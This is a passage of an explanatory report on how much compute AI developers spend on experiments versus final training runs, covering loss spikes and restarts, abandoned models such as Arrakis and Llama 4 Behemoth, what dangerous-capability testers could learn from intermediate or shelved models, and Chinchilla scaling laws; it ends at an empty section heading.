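Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company made SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, ablations and debugging took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run. That would make them at least a third of the combined total, though the figure is second-hand and best treated as approximate. The team also restarted pretraining after 1 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the planned length.

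Marin, an open project that publishes its work as it happens, states that it records every step, including failed experiments. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links many experiments to a discussion, a training log and a conclusion. Marin's retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model counts tokens instead of processor time, so it doesn't give the share of computing that went to development. Processor hours would be hard to compare anyway, because the run moved from one generation of Google's chips to an older one (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025).

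Measured in tokens, the full-size training that Marin discarded was 17 percent as large as the training behind its finished model. The finished model learned from 6.437 trillion tokens. The team used another 1.074 trillion in a last stage that it discarded after finding questions from a mathematics test in the training data and a fault in how it shuffled the data. Short diagnostic restarts, also discarded, used about 0.02 trillion more.

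Marin's total for the finished model includes 2.679 trillion tokens of training on a design that the team later abandoned because of loss spikes. These tokens count towards the final model because the team carried the trained weights over into a new design. If the team had started again from scratch, the same tokens would have counted as a failed run.

### Why the shares differ

| Project | Final runs' share | Total divided by final runs | Measure |
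|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Under 4% | Over 25 | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 5.6 | GPU-hours |
| BLOOM | 31% | 3.2 | GPU-hours, one cluster |
| OPT | About 50% | About 2 | Carbon emissions |
| Earlier OLMo models | 67% | 1.5 | Energy |
| SmolLM3 | At most 67% | At least 1.5 | GPU-hours |

The last four projects are compatible with the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024. Olmo 3 and Moshi are above it.

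Much of Moshi's high ratio of total compute to final-run compute comes from the novelty of its main speech model. That model had few precedents, and its development and training together took about 40 times the compute of its final run. The multiple was about 6.5 for Helium, a fairly standard text model. The speech generator is a variant of the main model, and Kyutai built it once the main design was settled. The generator's final runs took 8 to 11 percent of its total compute, compared with 1 to 4 percent for the main model. Kyutai built all of these modules within one project, so differences in how compute was recorded are unlikely to explain the gap.

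López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that Kyutai had to do more of its experiments at scale because speech models lacked the body of experience behind text models. Developers of text models can use scaling laws to try ideas on small models first. SmolLM3 fits this explanation, since Hugging Face started from an established design and changed it only where tests showed a benefit.

Morrison and colleagues say the development share rose between the earlier OLMo models and Olmo 3 because there were more training stages, but their figures only partly support this. The 2025 tally already included experiments on mid-training and data mixtures. Olmo 3's development share is 79.5 percent for pretraining, mid-training and data mixing alone, and 82.2 percent with all the post-training stages added. So most of the rise came from kinds of work that Ai2 was already doing, on a much larger scale. Development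 makes up a high share of post-training, but post-training was too small a part of Olmo 3's total to change the overall figure much.

The results also depend on what each tally includes. The Olmo 3 tally leaves out synthetic data, and adding it would lower the final runs' share of operating emissions from 19 to 16 percent.

A tally also depends on when counting starts. Kyutai was a new laboratory when it began Moshi, so its logs include early exploration that an established laboratory might have done under a previous project. Olmo 3 built on lessons from several earlier OLMo models, and the work behind those lessons is counted in the earlier tally or not at all. The 17.8 percent figure therefore overstates the share of the underlying work that went into the final runs, by an unknown amount.

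### How far the records agree with the spending estimates

Denain and Wu's estimates of the final runs' share of spending range from 9.6 percent at OpenAI to 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Olmo 3's share of GPU-hours, 17.8 percent, falls between them. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because a share of GPU-hours equals a share of spending if all GPU-hours cost the same.

Morrison and colleagues treat the match as corroboration and conclude that a high development share is probably characteristic of modern language models. The agreement is loose, however, because Denain and Wu's figures cover all of a company's spending on R&D compute, while the Olmo 3 tally covers one family of models and excludes synthetic data. Ai2 also runs other projects, so its company-wide figure could be quite different.

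Both kinds of evidence indicate that final runs took a minority of the compute in recent projects with many training stages, and the Olmo 3 figure doesn't depend on guesses about prices or training FLOP. But it can't narrow the estimate for any particular company, because the share varies widely between projects. Moshi's share is less than half of OpenAI's, and the older OLMo models' share is about three times MiniMax's.

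In the 2026 paper, Morrison and colleagues also draw the wrong conclusion from the fact that experiments use hardware less efficiently than final runs do. They infer that the gap between the two would be even larger in FLOP, but it would be smaller, as it is for company spending. If the final runs had twice the utilization of the experiments, they would account for 30 percent of Olmo 3's FLOP instead of 17.8 percent.

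The energy figures don't show the true ratio. Multiplying the development hours at each stage by the final runs' power use gives almost exactly the development emissions the paper reports, which suggests the paper assumed that experiments draw as much power as final runs.

### Which experiments produce a model worth testing

A safety researcher can't tell from a GPU-hour total how capable the models involved were, because that depends on each model's size and on how much training it had already received when the experiment began.

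Post-training trials are the most promising because they start from a finished base model. In Olmo 3, experiments with fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL took 1.64 million GPU-hours, or 24 percent of development. The RL experiments alone took 1.3 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat the final RL run 13 times for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, or about 130 times for the 7-billion-parameter one. The tally doesn't divide the experiments by model size. Ai2 worked out its recipe on the smaller models, so many of the experiments probably used 7 billion parameters, the same size as one released model but much smaller than the best one.

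Some of the smallest runs belong in this group. Fine-tuning Moshi's main model took less than 1 percent of the project's compute, and no fine-tuning run used more than a GPU-month. But each one started from a model that had already learned speech from 7 million hours of audio. A tester who looked only at the 13 percent of runs that used most of the compute would miss all of these fine-tuning runs.

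Developers also train full-size models only briefly. Of the 813 development runs in the 2025 OLMo tally, 531 used models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the sizes of the largest models Ai2 released from that work. But the average 7-billion-parameter experiment used about half a megawatt-hour, a three-hundredth of the energy used by the final OLMo 2 run at that size. That is enough to train a model from scratch on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in the final run. Such a model has the released version's architecture but very little of its knowledge. Other runs of the same length started from an already trained model to test mid-training recipes, and would have produced far more capable models.

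*Cracks in the Foundation* illustrates how large differences between full-size models can go undetected early in training. Its 26 models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and took more than 170,000 GPU-hours in total, but each was trained on only 140 billion tokens before its extension to long texts, about 2 percent of the pretraining data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. At that point, the models scored almost alike on 16 standard benchmarks. After each was trained on another 10 billion tokens with long documents, their scores on a long-document test ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The average of the 16 earlier benchmarks explained only 17 percent of that variation. A cause of these differences was present in the architecture from the start.

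Many ablations use both a smaller model and less data than the final run. The SmolLM3 team mostly used a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). That is a third of the final model's parameters and 0.4 percent of its data, so each of these ablations took roughly a seven-hundredth of the final run's compute. That is enough to compare two designs by their loss, but far too little to produce the skills that safety tests measure, such as carrying out a long task in several steps.

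Large models that a developer trains and then sets aside are rarer and much more useful to test. One of BLOOM's intermediate models had 104 billion parameters and used 62 percent as much electricity as the final run. Marin's team discarded a version of its model that was as large as the finished one and had trained on the same number of tokens. The discarded version averaged 63.0 across 19 tests, compared with 65.2 for the finished model. The gap was much wider on HumanEval, a programming test, where the discarded version scored 29.3 and the finished model scored 42.7. Testing the discarded version would therefore have underestimated the finished model's programming score by almost a third.

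## Loss spikes, restarts and abandoned runs

Marin's team discarded a full-size version of its model and published an account of what went wrong. Companies with larger models rarely publish such accounts. Outsiders learn about problems in the largest training runs from short passages in technical reports, or mostly from the press if the model was never released.

People use "failure" for several different events. In an interruption, the training job stops, usually because a machine has broken. The model is unharmed, and training can continue from the latest snapshot. In a loss spike, the machines work normally but the loss suddenly jumps, which means the model has become worse at predicting text. A failed run ends with an unusable model. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) also describes jobs that get stuck without crashing, which engineers have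 to restart too. A single run can go through hundreds of interruptions and spikes and still produce a good model, so the number of restarts doesn't show how many runs failed.

### How a loss spike arises

At each training step, the model predicts the text in a batch of documents, and the software calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls how far they move. If a move is too large, it overshoots and the model's predictions get worse. Gradients at the new position are often large too, so the next moves may also overshoot. The loss returns to its old level within a few steps in a mild spike but stays high in a severe one.

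Moves can become too large because the optimizer works with out-of-date information. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average *v* of each parameter's squared gradients and divides by its square root:

new *v* = *β* × old *v* + (1 − *β*) × gradient²

move = learning rate × smoothed gradient ÷ √*v*

With *β* = 0.999, a common setting, *v* needs about a thousand steps to adapt. If a parameter's gradients stay near zero for 3,000 steps, *v* shrinks to about 5 percent of its old value, and √*v* to about 22 percent. When gradients of the old size return, the optimizer divides them by a √*v* that is far too small, and the parameter moves three to four times as far as before. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern in a language model with 187 million parameters. Gradients in certain layers shrank before a spike, and spikes became less frequent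 with a lower *β*, which makes *v* adapt faster. Developers can also cause this lag themselves. According to *COPUS* (2026), raising the batch size mid-run also raises the learning rate while *v* still reflects the old gradients, so the moves are too large until *v* catches up.

Another cause is growth in the model's attention scores, which determine how much weight it gives each earlier word. The model computes each score by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It then applies the exponential function to the scores, so a word that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. If the scores keep growing during training, nearly all the weight falls on a single word, and a small change in the parameters can abruptly shift it to a different one.

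The scores a model outputs for possible next words can grow in the same way. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied why this does damage in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. Adam tends to make the average output score drift upward or downward over a long run. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But developers save time by using short number formats. One of these, bfloat16, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If two words have scores of 3.5 and 4.5, the second is 2.7 times as probable as the first. If drift adds 256 to both, the scores become 259.5 and 260.5, which both round to 260, so the model gives the two words equal probability.

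Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on models with 28 million parameters by changing only the precision of the output layer. Training broke down sooner at lower precision. At 32-bit precision, the scores still grew, but training stayed stable to the end.

Chen and colleagues also found that this kind of breakdown can come very late in training. Two models with 404 million parameters had almost the same loss for most of a long run, but then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered. They call this a time-bomb spike. It wastes more than an early failure because most of the budget is gone before anyone can see a problem. Their models were small, and they deliberately raised the learning rates to reproduce what happens in larger ones, so the experiments are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it occurs in frontier runs.

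Bad batches of data are only part of the cause of loss spikes. Google's PaLM team retrained on the batches surrounding a spike, starting from a different snapshot, and saw no spike. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that triggered a spike only postponed the next one. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) could not trace spikes to any particular training example, although they never occurred in models with fewer than 10 layers. Data still affects the risk. Meta left some collections out of the training data for its OPT model partly because they made gradients spike more often in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, which fits all of these results.

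### How developers repair a run

The standard response to a spike is to restart training from a snapshot saved before it. If the spike returns, engineers can go back further, skip the batches that came just before it, or lower the learning rate. Ling's developers automated a gentler version that discards the update that caused the spike, mixes its data back in at a random later point, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

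Many spikes need no response. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect the model, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. When training its open model *K2-V2* (2025), the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi went back to an earlier snapshot only for wide spikes.

Other fixes aim to prevent spikes. Gradient clipping limits the overall length of the gradient. With a limit of 1, the software divides a gradient of length 5 by 5, which keeps its direction but makes the update smaller. Normalization rescales the numbers passing between a model's layers to a standard size. *Spike No More* (2023) derived two conditions under which gradients stay within bounds: the parameters in each layer should start small, and the signal that bypasses the layers should be large by comparison. Models that met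 both conditions avoided spikes and could train at a higher learning rate.

It is also possible to cap attention scores directly. The Kimi team at Moonshot AI did this for its Kimi K2 model with a method called MuonClip. After every step, the software finds the largest attention score and compares it with a limit *t*:

*η* = the smaller of *t* ÷ (largest score) and 1

The software then shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys so that their product is multiplied by *η*. If the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400, *η* is 0.25, so the software can halve both sets of parameters to bring the largest score down to 100. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another developer using the method with a limit of 100 and checking only every ten steps.

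### OPT, PaLM and Llama 3

The early reports disclose the most. Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 992 GPUs over about two months and released its engineers' logbook with it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. The team also replaced over 100 machines.

Zhang and colleagues discuss problems with the loss separately from these interruptions. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier snapshot. It learned to choose snapshots after which the numbers in the model's last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. Early in training, it also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. Some fixes failed. For example, the team tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and it went back to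 Adam. The team improvised much of this, so some of the experimenting took place during the final training run.

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year, had roughly 20 loss spikes at irregular intervals. Each time, the team went back to a snapshot from about 100 steps before the spike and, according to *ZClip* (2025), skipped several hundred batches. Skipping worked even though the replay test had shown that the data alone didn't cause the spikes. A spike probably requires a vulnerable model and an unlucky batch at the same time, so removing either one prevents it. In a much worse case cited by *ZClip*, the developers of a 65-billion-parameter model needed 30 extra days to deal with spikes.

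By 2024, Meta was training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Because the GPUs work in lockstep, one broken GPU can force the whole job to restart.

Llama 3's training was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average, or every 3.1 hours counting only unexpected interruptions. *TrainMover* (2024) gives its average time to failure as 2.7 hours, which is close to the figure for all interruptions and so appears to include planned maintenance. OPT had about two restarts a day, compared with nearly nine a day for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many GPUs.

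How much training such interruptions waste depends on how often the developer saves a snapshot. On average, a crash destroys half the work done between two snapshots, and restarting takes time as well:

share of time lost ≈ (½ × time between snapshots + restart time) ÷ time between interruptions

If Meta had saved a snapshot every 20 minutes and needed 10 minutes to restart, it would have lost about 12 percent of its time. With a snapshot every two hours, it would have lost about 42 percent. The snapshot intervals and restart time are illustrative, but the gap between the two results shows why Meta worked on faster saving and restarts. With frequent snapshots, even hundreds of interruptions waste far less computing time than one failed run of the same size.

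### Reports of smooth runs

Several later reports describe almost no trouble. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls training "remarkably stable", with no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks (returns to an earlier snapshot). The Kimi team reports training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero training spike". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, shows the loss at every step after the first few and reports a single spike in 17.6 trillion tokens.

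These claims are weaker than they look, because they cover different things. DeepSeek says only that it had no spikes the model couldn't recover from, and a run could fit that description and still have hundreds of small spikes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the institute behind K2-V2 (and unrelated to Kimi K2), describes roughly such a run. It classifies the training of its 3.7-billion-parameter model as stable, although the run had 225 spikes by its strict statistical definition and needed one rollback.

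A final run can also be smooth because engineers fixed problems earlier. While training with the Muon optimizer, StepFun occasionally saw sharp loss spikes that the model did not recover from. The spikes came and went unpredictably, and resuming from a nearby snapshot often avoided them. That suggested a rounding problem, which the team traced to one calculation in bfloat16. The spikes stopped after the team switched that calculation to a more precise format. Since the published curve has only one spike, the others must have happened in different runs or in stretches of training that StepFun discarded. That training used compute that the published curve doesn't show.

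Stability has not improved steadily either. DeepSeek's next large model was much less stable than DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "notable instability challenges" in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks helped only temporarily, because the spikes came back. The models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. DeepSeek found that spikes consistently occurred alongside extreme values in these layers, and that the router seemed to make those values more extreme.

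DeepSeek capped the extreme values and had the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters than the rest of the model. Using the older copy weakened the feedback between the router and the experts but made training about 20 percent slower, so the software switched it on only after detecting a spike, together with a short rollback, and later switched it off. DeepSeek says the overhead over the whole run was negligible, and that it doesn't fully understand why either repair works.

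Nearly all these reports concern pretraining, but later stages have problems too. Ai2 lost a day or more of RL training on Olmo 3.

### The K2-Horizon record

The fullest public count of spikes and restarts comes from *K2-Horizon*, whose developers published the training logs of all six models. The largest, a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.

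*K2-Horizon* counts a spike when the loss rose above its recent level by more than five times its usual fluctuation. The count covers both the training that led to the finished model and the branches that the team erased by going back to a snapshot. In the largest model's pretraining, 154 spikes occurred in the training that the team kept and 222 on erased branches, so the final loss curve leaves out 59 percent of them. The PaLM team's count of about 20 isn't comparable, because that team recorded spikes that made it intervene, while *K2-Horizon* includes very brief ones. Half of the spikes in the training that the team kept from the first phase of pretraining lasted four steps or fewer.

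Software handled most of the spikes. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the recent loss and, if it had stayed too high, restarted training from a snapshot. The team saved a snapshot about every 250 steps, so most restarts lost little progress. On 40 occasions the run went back further, by up to 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest one in its phase, the discarded steps would equal 36 percent of the run's length, but the true figure is probably far lower.

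A spike can recur even after repeated restarts. In one stretch, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The software restarted training from the snapshot at step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same point in five of the six attempts that got that far. Training got past that point only after an engineer rolled it back to step 196,000. More spikes followed, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.

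This resembles PaLM's replay test. If the restarts used the same data in the same order, that data caused spikes from one snapshot but not from another. The snapshot at step 199,500 was apparently already vulnerable, although its loss looked normal. One of the six attempts had no spike, so chance also played some part.

The six models differed widely, and size doesn't explain the differences. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks, including one of 22,124 steps, while the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13. The learning rate probably matters more. Five of the six models trained at the peak rate until the end of pretraining, and their spikes continued late into the run. The smallest model's rate fell over time, and 91 percent of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. During mid-training, which mostly used a much lower rate, the largest model needed only three rollbacks.

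None of the six was a failed run, but the record shows that the boundary of a "final training run" is unclear. The erased branches count toward the total GPU-hours billed to the job but not toward the steps behind the finished model.

### Testing a model from an unstable run

Instability affects safety testing because a snapshot may perform worse than those taken just before and after it. A dangerous-capability test on a snapshot taken during a wide loss spike could give a falsely reassuring result.

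A tester can't tell from the loss whether a snapshot's scores are only temporarily low. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, one snapshot's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The loss didn't spike, and both scores had recovered by the next snapshot the team evaluated. The largest model had similar brief drops on tests of reasoning and programming. Testing two or three neighbouring snapshots would protect against mistaking a brief drop for a lasting one, but would take two or three times as much testing.

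Damage can also build up with little effect on the loss. StepFun found that the output of a few experts in the deepest layers was growing rapidly while the other experts behaved normally and the loss hardly changed. Its engineers noticed because they also tracked the ratio of the largest to the median output in each layer. Limiting the experts' parameters only delayed the growth, but clipping the values inside the experts stopped it.

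A developer must save the model often to recover from hardware faults and spikes, so there is nearly always a recent snapshot that testers could use, but most snapshots aren't kept for long. The K2-Horizon team deleted older ones to save space and usually kept one every 5,000 steps, or about every 168 billion tokens for the largest model. Models from erased branches are even less likely to survive.

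### Arrakis

Some large efforts end without a release, and the earliest well-known case at a leading company is OpenAI's Arrakis. *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*, by Victor and Holmes, first reported the story in The Information in October 2023. OpenAI's engineers started on the model in late 2022, about when ChatGPT became popular, and meant it to make the chatbot cheaper to run. OpenAI and Microsoft were finalising a $10 billion investment at the time, and OpenAI also hoped to show Microsoft how quickly it could produce new models.

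OpenAI began training Arrakis in the spring of 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*. Arrakis was partly a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, as mixture-of-experts models do. The results were disappointing, and OpenAI abandoned the model after about a month of adjustments. Fortune (2023) reported that the decision disappointed some Microsoft executives. The Decoder reported that OpenAI might use some of the work in another planned model, Gobi.

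On this account, Arrakis was an abandoned run and possibly a failed one. The model wasn't good enough, and no report mentions a crash or a loss spike. OpenAI cancelled the run soon after training began, which suggests that it spent much less than a full run would have cost, but the reports give no figures for computing or money.

### Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was a much larger loss, and it is better documented because Meta had announced it. In April 2025, Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed Behemoth, which it called "one of the smartest LLMs" (Reuters, *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*). In May, the Wall Street Journal reported a delay until autumn or later. Engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially, according to Nusca's (2025) summary of the story, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Meta declined to comment to the Journal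 and had never publicly committed to a release date.

In July, the New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because of poor internal performance. Members of the company's new Superintelligence Lab were discussing whether to abandon it for a closed model, the newspaper's sources said (OODA Loop, *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*). A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would continue to release leading open models, but added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically" (BusinessGhana, *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*). In August, the Times reported that the lab had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch (Slashdot, *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*, 2025).

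According to *Llama 4*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters, used 288 billion of them for each token, and trained on over 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 GPUs. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization on H100s, that is about 36 million GPU-hours, or $73 million at $2 per GPU-hour. By this estimate, the abandoned model took more than four times as many GPU-hours as the entire Olmo 3 project, including all its experiments.

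Behemoth was a finished model that failed only by Meta's standards at the time. According to the same notes, Meta had claimed that it outperformed GPT-4.5. If that was even roughly true, Meta shelved one of the most capable models of early 2025.

### Delayed and renamed models

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a company has abandoned a model, postponed it or renamed it. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5 by the middle of 2024. In February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4.5 would come first and GPT-5 later in the year, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then released GPT-4.5, which it had called Orion internally.

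That decision has a large effect on the spending estimates. GPT-4.5 accounts for about $390 million of the estimated $480 million for OpenAI's final runs. If OpenAI had shelved the model, that money would count as development, and the final runs' share of R&D compute spending would fall from 9.6 percent to 1.8 percent, even though the training would have been the same. A company's development share in any one year can therefore depend heavily on whether it releases a single model.

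The case of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus is less clear. The Decoder states that it was never released and counts it among the company's setbacks. But the lack of a release doesn't show that a training run failed, or how far one got. Anthropic may have judged a working model too expensive to serve or moved on to a better design.

A developer may also pause work on a model without abandoning it. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra because of concerns about the model's cyber capabilities but said it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

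### Why there is no failure rate

Outsiders can't calculate an abandonment rate from these cases because they don't know how many large runs companies have started or abandoned. Arrakis became public because people talked to reporters, and Behemoth because Meta had already advertised it. A model with no public name and no disappointed partner could be abandoned without any report. Expensive and embarrassing cases are also more likely to leak, so the known ones are probably not typical.

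The complete records don't supply the missing information either, because Kyutai cancelled most of Moshi's failed runs early. Nobody knows whether a company that commits tens of millions of dollars to one run fails more often, because it is trying something new at a larger scale, or less often, because it has done trial runs first.

### Whether anyone tested the abandoned models

There are no known public results of dangerous-capability tests on Arrakis or Behemoth. The teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests on it after Meta announced the Superintelligence Lab, according to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, Slashdot's summary of the Times' report. The summary doesn't specify what kind of tests these were. They may have measured only ordinary performance, and Meta may have run safety tests earlier without publishing them.

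Still, the order of events is plausible for any company. Testing a large model takes staff and computing, and managers have less reason to pay for them once they lose interest in releasing the model. For some risks that makes sense, since the public can't misuse a model it never gets. But staff could still use the model internally, and a thief could copy its parameters. Poor performance as a product also isn't good evidence that a model is harmless. A company can reject a model because it costs too much to run or only matches a competitor, even if it is better at finding software vulnerabilities than anything the company has released.

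## How small experiments prepare a large run

Developers can usually afford only one run at the largest size, so they first settle as many questions as possible on models that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to train. This works if results from the small models also hold for the large one, which depends on the kind of question.

### The design of an ablation

To run an ablation, a team trains one model with a recipe it already trusts, called the baseline, and another with a single change to that recipe. It then gives both models the same tests. Any difference in their scores should come from the change or from chance.

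Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used this design at Ai2 to build Dolma, a training collection of three trillion tokens. For each important decision about the data, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters and compared it with a baseline on eight public test sets. They stopped each run at 150 billion tokens because finishing it would have cost too much. At 40 percent utilization, a run of that size takes about 760 H100-hours, or $1,500 at $2 per hour.

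One of these ablations compared rules for cleaning web pages. A single rule, which removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, worked better than both the full set of rules it came from and another laboratory's set. Combining the single rule with the other laboratory's set worked best, which the team knew only because it had also trained a model on that combination.

Testing one change at a time doesn't show how changes work in combination. With ten yes-or-no choices, a team needs 11 runs to compare each change with the baseline, but 1,024 to try every combination. A check that needs far fewer runs is to put all the best choices into one recipe and then take them out one at a time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues did this for RL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) and found that most of the choices mattered less in the combined recipe than they had individually.

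Random variation between runs also limits what researchers can learn from an ablation. When Khatri and colleagues ran the same RL recipe three times, their estimate of the highest pass rate it could reach varied by about 0.02 in either direction. If two recipes differ by less than that, the difference is weak evidence that one is better.

### Design choices that matter only later

The 26 models in *Cracks in the Foundation* cost about 6,500 H100-hours each, which makes them expensive for ablations. The researchers traced much of the gap that opened between them after long-document training to four design choices, all of which at least one well-known model family has made:

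- QK norm, which rescales the queries and keys behind the attention scores to keep training stable.
- Grouped-query attention, in which several queries share the same keys to save memory.
- Sliding windows, which let most layers see only the nearest 4,096 tokens.
- Pretraining on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, which is faster.

Most of these choices did little harm on their own. Sliding windows lowered the score on the long-document test by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. The number of these four choices in a model explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, while the loss at the end of pretraining explained 29 percent.

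More training didn't remove the gap. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long-document training than Meta's Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. In a comparison of two designs, the difference remained after 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

A team that looked only at loss and stability could reasonably have chosen the designs that did badly. QK norm, the most harmful of the four, prevented failures in some models. Without QK norm, models that applied normalization after each layer's calculations always diverged before 140 billion tokens.

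The remedy is to put the small model through the later stage too. Differences between designs were already visible when the researchers began the long-document training after 70 billion tokens, and they became clearer after 140 billion. The long-document training added only about 7 percent to the tokens each model was trained on. This approach works only for later stages the developer already has in mind.

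### A formula for the loss

An ablation compares recipes at one size. To plan a large run, a developer also needs to know how much a recipe improves with more compute, and whether to spend that compute on a larger model or on more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this scaling law to their losses:

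L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

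For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58

and for one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens,

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Training compute grows with N × D, so the second model needs 4,900 times as much as the first, or about 413,000 H100-hours instead of 84 at 40 percent utilization. A loss of 2.58 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8 percent. That probability is about 14 percent at a loss of 1.94 and would be 18 percent at the floor of 1.69.

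Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla to test their analysis. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less data. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, slightly worse than the 1.94 it predicts for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### The corrected constants

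The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early, as the team later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the published formula less accurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of the training runs in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They fitted the formula again and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

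| Constants | Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Floor (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 2.58 | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| Original, before rounding | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| Re-estimated | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

Before rounding, the original constants give the same predicted loss as the new ones for the small model, which is similar in size to many of the models used in the fit. The predictions differ by 0.05 for the large model, which is well outside that size range. Under the re-estimated formula, lowering the large model's loss by 0.05 would take about ten times the compute. Two fits can therefore match the small runs about equally well but predict different results for a much larger run.

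The correction also changes how a developer should divide its compute. With a fixed budget, making the model 1 percent larger means using about 1 percent less data. The best division is where these two changes cancel out:

α × (A ÷ N^α) = β × (B ÷ D^β)

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left side and 0.046 on the right, so a smaller model trained on more data should have done better. Those constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20. With Epoch AI's re-estimated constants, both sides are about 0.028, which fits the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had also found with two other methods. Epoch AI warned that many results based on the old constants might need revising, including some of its own.

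*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original advice in several ways and found that it held up. But the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A company that will serve a model to many users may prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because it costs less to run. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

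### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

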